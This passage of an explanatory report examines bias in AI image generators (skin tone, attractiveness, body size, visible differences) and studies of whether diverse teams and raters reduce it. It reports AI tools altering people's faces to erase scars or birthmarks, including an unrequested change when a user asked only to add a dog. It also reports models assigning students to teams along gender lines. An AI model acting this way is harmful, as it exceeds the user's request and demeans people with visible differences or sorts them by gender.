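Skin tone also varied by occupation, averaging 3.36 for the ten occupations with the lightest faces and 5.25 for the ten with the darkest. Pharmacists and data scientists were near the light end and shepherds near the dark end, although junior plumbers were among the lightest for all three generators. Some of the darkest occupations had regional names, such as "auto rickshaw driver" and "boda boda rider" (a motorcycle-taxi rider in East Africa), and darker skin is realistic for those jobs. They don't skew the income comparison because each occupation appears equally often at both income levels.

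### Skin tone and stigma

Wilson and colleagues looked for similar associations with 93 stigmatized identities, including mental illnesses, disabilities, a criminal record, old age and membership of some ethnic groups. They made 50 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, all from 2022 or 2023, and another 50 of "a person" with no stigma mentioned. Every prompt asked for daylight and a neutral background. The table gives average skin lightness (L*), with lower numbers for darker skin:

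| Person in the prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma mentioned | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| All stigmatized identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Ethnic groups | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| "Working class or poor" | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

Skin in the pictures of stigmatized people was about 14% darker in XL than in version 1.5, and less red. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as a growing association between stigma and the skin tones that attract discrimination. But the pictures with no stigma mentioned also darkened, by 13%, so most of the change wasn't specific to stigma. XL may draw people with darker skin in general, or light everyone less brightly. XL drew disabled people with slightly lighter skin than people with no stigma.

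The evidence of a stereotype is stronger for some groups. Between version 2.1 and XL, the average lightness for Black people fell from 45.9 to 32.7, while the average for people with no stigma hardly changed. Depictions of working-class or poor people became 38% darker between version 1.5 and XL. That figure comes from a single prompt with 50 pictures per version, but the drop is nearly three times the overall drop and fits the later results on income.

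Skin tones also became more uniform. Wilson and colleagues measured how far each picture was from the average skin colour for its prompt, using ΔE, a score for how different two colours look. When ΔE is below 5, people can hardly tell two skin tones apart. The average fell from 8.2 in version 1.5 to 4.6 in XL for stigmatized identities, and from 8.0 to 4.8 for people with no stigma. Skin tones in XL's pictures also varied 19% to 32% less in lightness than those in three collections of photographs.

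According to the study, XL gives stigmatized people less variety than others, because 65% of the pictures of stigmatized people had a smaller ΔE than the average for people with no stigma. However, the share was about 60% in the two older versions, where the two groups had nearly equal averages. A few pictures with a very high ΔE can raise an average and leave most of the others below it, so a share of 60% or more doesn't by itself show a difference between the groups.

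Versions 2.1 and XL also drew multiracial people with dark skin, although most multiracial Americans have some white ancestry. Wilson and colleagues compare this to the "one-drop rule", which assigned people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. But they counted any skin lightness (L*) of 60 or less as dark, and the average for people with no stigma was also below 60 in both versions.

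In tests by XL's developers, people preferred its pictures to those of version 2.1 by a wide margin, even though XL's range of skin tones was evidently narrower.

### Beauty norms

Generators may also draw some groups as less attractive than others. In the October 2026 audit by Alvero and colleagues, which included GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces had the lowest attractiveness scores. The scoring programs might simply favour white faces, so the researchers compared the gap between white and Black faces in photographs with the gap in generated pictures. They also adjusted the second gap for skin lightness, apparent age, facial fat and blur. The figures are in standard deviations:

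| Scoring program | Photographs | Generated faces | Generated faces, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The gap was much wider in generated faces than in photographs on all three measures, so bias in the scoring programs can't easily explain it. Adjusting for skin lightness made little difference, which suggests that light skin isn't the main reason white faces scored higher. Naming a race in the prompt seems to change other features of the face that affect the scores. But lighting could have made the measure of skin lightness unreliable, in which case the adjustment would be too small.

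Generated faces of every group tend to be unusually good-looking. Alvero and colleagues had 550 American adults rate the attractiveness of 1,374 faces from 1 to 7. None of the prompts used to generate faces mentioned looks. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10, and pictures from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

In human ratings, the gap in attractiveness between Midjourney's generated faces and photographs grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8. In automated measures, it shrank from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.36. The programs used for the automated measures were trained on photographs of real people and may miss whatever makes newer generated faces attractive. A developer who relied on these programs alone would have believed that the faces were becoming more ordinary.

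Seeing AI-generated faces can affect how people judge others. In an experiment, 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer-service job. One group saw profiles of twelve real people mixed with eight that had AI-generated faces. A comparison group saw unedited photographs in place of the eight generated faces. The first group would have interviewed 72.5% of the twelve real people, compared with 77.4% in the comparison group. It also rated the twelve as slightly less trustworthy than the comparison group did. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

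The effect on interviews was barely statistically significant. The researchers had also chosen very attractive generated faces, rated 5.75 on average compared with 2.99 for the photographs they replaced, so ordinary generated pictures might have a smaller effect or none.

Image generators tend to draw light-skinned, young people even when a prompt describes someone's features. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a smaller generator, F-Lite, to draw people with flattering, unflattering or neutral traits, such as bright blue eyes or a wide nose. Sixty social media users in the UK, aged 20 to 35, rated 1,200 of the pictures. They saw people with lighter skin in 86.5% of those pictures and younger people in 74%.

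Dinkar and colleagues expected the generators to leave out traits that people often call ugly, but overall the raters saw no clear difference in how well the pictures matched flattering, unflattering and neutral descriptions. The raters also agreed much less about which faces looked filtered or exaggeratedly ugly than about skin tone and age. The study is therefore better evidence that the generators skew towards young, light-skinned people than that they leave out unflattering features.

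### Body size

Researchers have measured body size in fewer pictures. University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images* reports that Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues coded 300 pictures from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports that 120 of these came from prompts such as "a full-body portrait photo image of a female". None of the 120 showed a woman over 40, a bald man or a physically disabled person. MedBound Times' *AI is Perpetuating Unrealistic Body Ideals, Objectification and a lack of Diversity* says that 87.5% of the study's pictures of women showed thin bodies and that no picture showed a larger body.

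The World Health Organization estimates that about 16% of the world's adults had obesity in 2022. At that rate, about 19 of the 120 pictures would have shown someone with obesity, so chance can't plausibly explain why none did.

Athletes were even leaner, and 90% of the pictures for "an athlete" showed men. Low body fat is realistic in many sports, but it's harder to justify in pictures of people in general. *The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, a study of 48 pictures from the same three platforms, reports low or very low body fat in 95.6% of the non-athletes.

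Asking for beauty seems to narrow the range further. In 2024 The Washington Post asked these three tools for pictures of a "beautiful woman", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026). Every woman was thin, and only 9% had dark skin. This test shows how the tools depict beautiful women rather than women in general. All these tests used generators from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may draw a wider range of bodies.

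### Visible differences

Scars, birthmarks and skin conditions are examples of what campaigners call visible differences. The charity Changing Faces estimates that about five million people in the UK, or roughly one in 14, have a visible difference. Editing tools pose a particular problem for these people because the tools can alter a photograph of a real person.

*'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported on BBC Wales's tests of five AI tools. BBC Wales gave the tools photographs of people with visible differences and the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left clothing and hair unchanged, while Claude and Meta AI refused. When BBC Wales tried a second photograph, Gemini also refused, but ChatGPT and Grok made the edit again.

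The instruction implies that something should change without specifying what. Three tools treated the visible difference as what to remove, so they appear to associate "normal" with having no visible difference. The tests didn't measure how often this happens when users ask for something else, and they used too few photographs to rank the companies.

Two anecdotes describe changes to a person's appearance that nobody requested. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare genetic skin condition, found that a picture of her in a workplace newsletter had smooth skin and no redness. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange images. The design company Canva told reporters that it doesn't automatically retouch photos and was investigating, so the cause is still unclear. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes an AI tool that changed her face when she had asked only for a dog.

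One possible cause is that some editing tools redraw the whole picture, including parts the user wanted to keep. The redrawn face may then look more like the faces most common in the model's training data, which seldom have scars. Researchers could test this by requesting the same unrelated edit, such as adding a dog, to pictures of many people with and without visible differences, and measuring how much each face changed.

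Some users ask for such changes to other people's faces. In July 2026 the campaigner Katie Piper, who survived an acid attack in 2008, criticised a picture that Grok had made after someone asked it to "fix her face". PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (2026) quotes her asking what would happen if the target were a teenager or someone newly injured. A tool usually can't identify whose picture it has received. Blocking all such edits would prevent cases like Piper's, but it would also stop people from retouching their own photographs, for example to see how a scar might look after surgery.

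The opposite failure occurs when a generator fails to draw a physical difference the user wants shown. BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me* describes Jess Smith, a former Australian Paralympic swimmer whose left arm ends below the elbow. She uploaded a photograph and asked ChatGPT for a better headshot, but the results kept showing her with two arms or a metal prosthesis. ChatGPT told her it didn't have enough data, although a chatbot's explanation of its own mistakes is weak evidence of the cause. When she tried again in October 2025, after the BBC had asked about the problem, ChatGPT produced an accurate picture.

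## Studies of whether diverse teams and raters reduce bias

Few researchers have tested the workforce explanation by experiment. The largest experiment, which Columbia University researchers ran in 2019, used test-score prediction software, not a generator. It bears most directly on two of the workforce argument's four claims: that developers from under-represented groups write less biased systems, and that mixed teams make errors that are less correlated.

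### The Columbia experiment

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's maths test scores from biographical details of the kind found in a job application. The training data came from an OECD survey of adults' skills. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 people who weren't in the training data, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with those people's real scores.

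About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task counted as graded homework. These students averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The rest of the engineers were freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years of experience. Of all the engineers, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

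The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative samples |

When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial, also under the title *Biased Programmers?*, they described the biased training data as a "dataset of convenience" whose members fitted social stereotypes about who is good at maths. Suppose men and women both average 260 points on the test, but the women in the training sample average only 240. An algorithm that fits this sample well will predict 20 points too few for women, whoever wrote it. A common correction is to reweight the sample, as OpenAI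 did with its filtered pictures.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions, but a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to incentives, which for students were different pass marks and amounts of extra credit. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more with good data. If so, data and people aren't fully separate causes of bias, because poor data can also discourage the effort needed to correct it.

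The researchers found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, engineers from minority groups, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. To check for discrimination directly, they had the algorithms score pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's gender.

This result is more informative about women than about some racial groups. If 29% of the 400 engineers were women, each condition had about 29 women. Black or Latino engineers, at 5%, would have numbered only about 20, or five per condition, so the study could have missed even a fairly large difference. The researchers' four-page summary gives no results by age, and few of the bootcamp participants are likely to have been near retirement.

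Reminders made the algorithms more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance, not bias. The usual measure of error combines the two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an algorithm's predictions for women are 5 points too low on average, and their errors have a variance of 100. The average squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. If a reminder makes the engineer work more carefully and the variance falls to 80, the average squared error falls to 105, but the predictions for women are still 5 points too low on average.

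Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the guidance may have been better engineers to begin with, so their success is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions. Apart from the one-third figure, the summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and refers readers to a longer paper for the full results.

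The technology site VentureBeat corrected the headline and text of its article on the study because of "a misinterpretation of the paper's findings". The original headline was probably "Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias", judging by the link in We Count's *Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key*, a catalogue entry for the article. The replacement headline is also too strong. It says diverse teams reduce algorithmic bias, but the improvement the researchers found when they combined men's and women's work was in accuracy.

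### What averaging can fix

The engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. If one man's algorithm predicted too high a score for someone, another man's was likely to overpredict for the same person. The researchers then averaged the predictions of pairs of engineers. Men's and women's predictions were equally accurate, but their errors were unrelated, so more of the errors cancelled out when a man was paired with a woman.

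For two predictions that each have an error variance of 1, the earlier formula for the variance of an average simplifies to

(1 + ρ) / 2

When the two algorithms' predictions have a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.9, barely better than one prediction alone. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls to 0.6. But if both algorithms predict scores for women that are 0.5 too low, the average is also 0.5 too low. Adding the squared bias of 0.25 gives a total error of 1.15 for the similar pair and 0.85 for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's predictions are more accurate but just as biased against women.

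Averaging could reduce bias if the two algorithms were biased in opposite directions, or if one was much less biased than the other. This is unlikely in the Columbia data, where women's code was no less biased than men's. The benefit also depends on the engineers being about equally good. If the first engineer's errors had a variance of 1 and the second's were unrelated but had a variance of 3, the average would have a variance of (1 + 3)/4 = 1, no better than the first engineer alone.

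The averaging result was also less firmly planned than the main comparison between conditions. In the public part of the trial's registration, the researchers said they would compare men's algorithms with those of other engineers, but didn't mention correlated errors or combined predictions. They registered the trial 17 days after its stated start date.

The engineers in these pairs worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so the engineers could not correct or mislead each other. The researchers also fixed the task, the data and the measure of success in advance. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, criticise the experiment on these grounds. A mixed team might have its greatest influence earlier, for example by asking whether an employer should predict applicants' maths scores at all. They also argue that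 critical discussion can make a group more reliable by delaying agreement, though a company in a hurry may not want that delay.

Averaging also has no obvious equivalent among engineers who build an image generator. A company chooses a filter, a captioning model and a reward model for all its users, rather than blending images from a separate generator built by each engineer. If a mixed team makes better choices, it will be because its members persuade one another.

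### Teams that talk to each other

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 54 software students worked in pairs, so partners could persuade each other. Each pair had about an hour to discuss 24 proposed features for an AI system that would help a bank decide on loans, and to rate them from 1 (don't build) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fairness, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would have singled out applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra checks.

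The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their sexual orientation privately after the task. In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 both were heterosexual.

| Average decisions per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
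| Both kinds of good decision (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs were better at rejecting risky features and worse at promoting fair ones. The difference in mistakes is tiny. The averages work out to 28 mistakes across the 13 diverse pairs and 32 across the other 14, so two more mistakes by the diverse pairs would have reversed the comparison. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was so small. They present the results as tendencies, although the paper's title is worded more confidently.

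The pairs' written comments suggest a possible reason for the difference. Diverse pairs more often described debating their choices, and one said it had agreed on rules for breaking ties. The other pairs tended to describe smooth agreement. This fits Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's point about delayed agreement, but the comparison is less reliable because four of the other pairs declined to comment.

Even a larger gap in the ratings wouldn't show that mixing people caused it. A pair with two LGBTQIA+ students counted as diverse, and one student who cared about discrimination could have produced the same ratings alone. The groups may also have differed in sex, race or income. Nobody built the loan system, so the study measured judgements about fairness rather than bias in a finished product.

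Professionals who have worked in diverse teams tend to believe that the diversity helps. de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, questioned 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal, three of them by written questionnaire. The projects involved sign-language translation, computer models for an oil and gas company, language models in education, and face recognition for a cosmetics company.

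One participant described changing a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, and other visible skin conditions that standard models had failed to represent. The same participant said that computer vision often misreads people with dark skin, and that a team without racial and cultural diversity may take longer to notice and fix this. Another recalled that a deaf colleague had made the team rethink how people would interact with its system. A third said that having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked".

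These accounts make it plausible that mixed teams notice faults sooner, and the vitiligo example includes a change to the data. But the study didn't measure the systems before and after such changes or compare them with the work of less diverse teams. All the participants worked for the same company, and 20 of the 25 were White. They also weren't anonymous to the researchers, who acknowledge that some may have given socially acceptable answers. No participant reported conflict or other drawbacks of diversity, although earlier research on software teams has found both.

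The paper reports 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings from 22 interviews lasting 23 to 42 minutes each. Even at 23 minutes each, the interviews would have taken more than eight hours, which also casts doubt on the study's record-keeping.

### Code quality and bias

A third approach is to examine code that mixed teams have written. Cynthia and Roy (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality*, compared 195 public AI projects from academic research, each with two to six contributors. They counted the 39 projects with at least one woman as diverse. They used software to guess most contributors' sex from their names and locations.

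The diverse projects tended to have simpler code and fewer "code smells", which are signs that a program will be hard to maintain. They also had more "security hotspots", which are pieces of code that an automatic checker flags for review. Cynthia and Roy ran no significance tests on code quality because some groups were too small, with only five diverse projects among the medium-sized ones in that comparison.

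The diverse projects were also more popular, with a median of 42 copies made by other users, compared with 22 for the others. Team size could explain part of this. About 10% of the contributors the researchers identified were women. If women joined projects at random, a team of two would include at least one woman 19% of the time, and a team of six 47% of the time. Projects that were already popular may also have attracted more contributors, and so more women. Cynthia and Roy acknowledge that their findings are correlations and that experience or the type of project may matter.

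None of these measures detects social bias. A tidy, well-documented program can still train a generator on pictures that almost never show anyone over 60. Better code might make bias easier to find and repair, but the study didn't test that.

### How raters' backgrounds could affect a generator

The averaging calculation applies more directly to raters than to engineers, because developers combine many raters' judgements to train reward models and to decide which outputs are unsafe or offensive.

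Two datasets from Google-led teams let researchers compare how different groups judge the same material. DICES, published in 2023, contains conversations with chatbots, and DIVE, published in 2025, contains generated pictures. Both include many safety ratings for each item, along with the raters' age, sex and ethnicity. The DIVE team found that demographic groups differed in what they considered harmful, and that the differences depended on the kind of content.

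Recruiting a more varied panel may change little if developers then take a majority vote. Suppose 60% of older raters and 10% of younger ones would call a certain picture patronising, and a developer flags it if at least two of three randomly chosen raters object. The result depends on the share of older people in the pool:

| Older people in the rater pool | Chance that any one rater objects | Chance that the picture is flagged |
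|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 35% | 28% |
| 100% | 60% | 65% |

Adding more raters wouldn't solve the problem. A typical rater in the first two pools doesn't object, so a larger panel makes it more certain that the majority will accept the picture. Reporting older raters' judgements separately would reveal the objection in any of these pools, as long as enough older people had rated the picture.

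What counts as a diverse panel also depends on its purpose. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish between groups with equal shares, groups that match a population, and groups that give more weight to historically excluded people. Suppose a fifth of adults are over 65 and a developer wants 60 raters. A panel that matches the population would have 12 people over 65, while one with equal shares across three age bands would have 20. A developer who wants to know whether pictures insult older people might reasonably recruit only older raters, but that panel would be a poor guide to what users in general find attractive.

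Differences between raters can also affect a generator through preference tuning. Suppose younger raters prefer a picture of a young person to one of an old person 80% of the time, and older raters do so 40% of the time. In a pool with 10% older raters, the young person wins 76% of the choices, and in an evenly split pool 60%. The usual reward model turns these shares into scores that differ by the logarithm of the odds:

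log(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15 and log(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

Suppose a developer then tunes a generator that starts out drawing young and old people equally often. Under the tuning formula given earlier, with β at 0.5, young people would appear in about 91% of the pictures with the first pool and 69% with the second. Stronger tuning would increase both skews.

The preferences in this example are invented, but Cai and colleagues' experiment with a video generator supports the later steps, since reversing a reward model's preference between men and women changed who appeared. But they created those preferences themselves, so their result doesn't show how much the choices of real groups of raters would change a generator's output. A direct test would be to train separate reward models on the choices of older and younger people, tune a copy of the same generator with each, and compare who appears by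 default. If people of all ages prefer young faces, the two generators would produce similar results.

Even a well-chosen panel can miss a skew in a generator's default pictures if its members see one picture at a time. To notice it, they would have to see a large set of the pictures or a count of the ages in them.

### Older adults as evaluators

Sojib and colleagues recommend that older adults help evaluate AI-generated stories. They also suggest looking beyond a story's tone to who appears in it, what opportunities the characters get and who makes the decisions. In their study, people read 132 sets of stories about younger and older adults for recurring themes, but they didn't test whether older evaluators would find problems that others miss.

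Older readers could know things that younger ones don't. Sojib and colleagues cite research suggesting that older people who avoid a technology may have decided against it rather than failed to learn it. If a grandson in a story teaches his reluctant grandmother to bank online, a younger reader may see a happy ending, while an older one may wonder why nobody asked what she disliked about it. She could sensibly worry about fraud or prefer to deal with a bank clerk.

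But being older doesn't guarantee that someone will notice ageism. Sojib and colleagues cite an estimate that half the world's people hold ageist attitudes, and research showing that people can absorb age stereotypes in childhood and later apply them to themselves. An older evaluator might therefore find the helpful grandson natural.

Researchers could measure what older evaluators add by giving the same stories to people in their thirties and people over 70, without revealing the prompts. It would be most useful to compare the problems that only one group reported. To find out whether older evaluators' feedback reduces bias, a developer would then have to revise the model in response to each group's comments and measure bias in the new stories.

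Several studies of generated pictures, including those by Martens and colleagues and by Dinkar and colleagues, relied mostly on young judges. Older judges might have interpreted the expressions differently or set a different boundary between young and old.

### What a test on a generator would require

None of these studies varied the makeup of a team and then examined the images or text its generator produced. The Columbia experiment came closest because it measured bias in working algorithms, but those algorithms predicted scores rather than generating content.

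Researchers could run a similar experiment with generators by randomly assigning people to many teams, some mixed and some made up of similar people, and giving each team the same base model and the same budget for filtering, tuning and testing. They would then run neutral prompts through each finished generator and count the ages and skin tones that appeared. It would be best not to tell the teams that the experiment was about bias, since even a simple reminder changed the engineers' work at Columbia.

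Cost is probably the main obstacle. The number of teams matters much more than the number of pictures, because a thousand pictures from one generator still reflect only one team's decisions. Suppose the share of people over 60 varies between teams with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and mixed teams raise that share by 5 points on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need

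2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 5)² ≈ 63

teams of each kind, or about 126 generators. That would be very expensive with full-scale training, but possible if each team only adjusted a small open model.

Comparing companies instead would cost less but be much less informative, because there are only a few large developers and they differ in data, methods and customers as well as staff. Companies also change for reasons unrelated to hiring, as the face-analysis firms did after the *Gender Shades* audit.

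### When models write the code

The Columbia engineers worked before language models could write large programs. When models write much of the code and people mainly set goals and judge results, individual engineers' habits have less effect on the finished system. Engineers from different backgrounds who use the same coding model may also make similar mistakes.

The effect on averaging could be large. Suppose 70% of the variance in each engineer's errors comes from a coding model they all use, and the rest is unrelated. The correlation between any two engineers is then 0.7. The average of ten engineers' predictions has a variance of

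(1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.73

compared with 0.1 if all their errors were unrelated. Using different coding models would help only if those models made different mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* found that post-trained models tend to share theirs.

Coding models could also make bias easier to correct. Most of the Columbia engineers who received technical guidance didn't follow it, but a capable model could reweight a sample within minutes if asked. Someone would still have to suspect that the sample was unrepresentative and decide which groups to check. So the makeup of the team might matter less for writing code and more for choosing tests, although no experiment has tested this.

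Developers are also replacing human raters with models for some of the judging, as in the tuning of Lens. Using one model as the judge is like asking the same rater thousands of times, so its preferences don't average out. People of different ages and skin tones could still help write the scoring criteria and check a sample of the scores.

Models might also affect who does which job. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested how three models assigned invented students to software teams. Given plain profiles, every model made men's odds of joining the interface-design team at least 80% lower than women's, and the gap was widest with GPT-5.2. The models were more likely to put men than women in core development. If a company let a model assign its staff, most of the people making the central technical decisions could be men, even if the company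 employed equal numbers of men and women.
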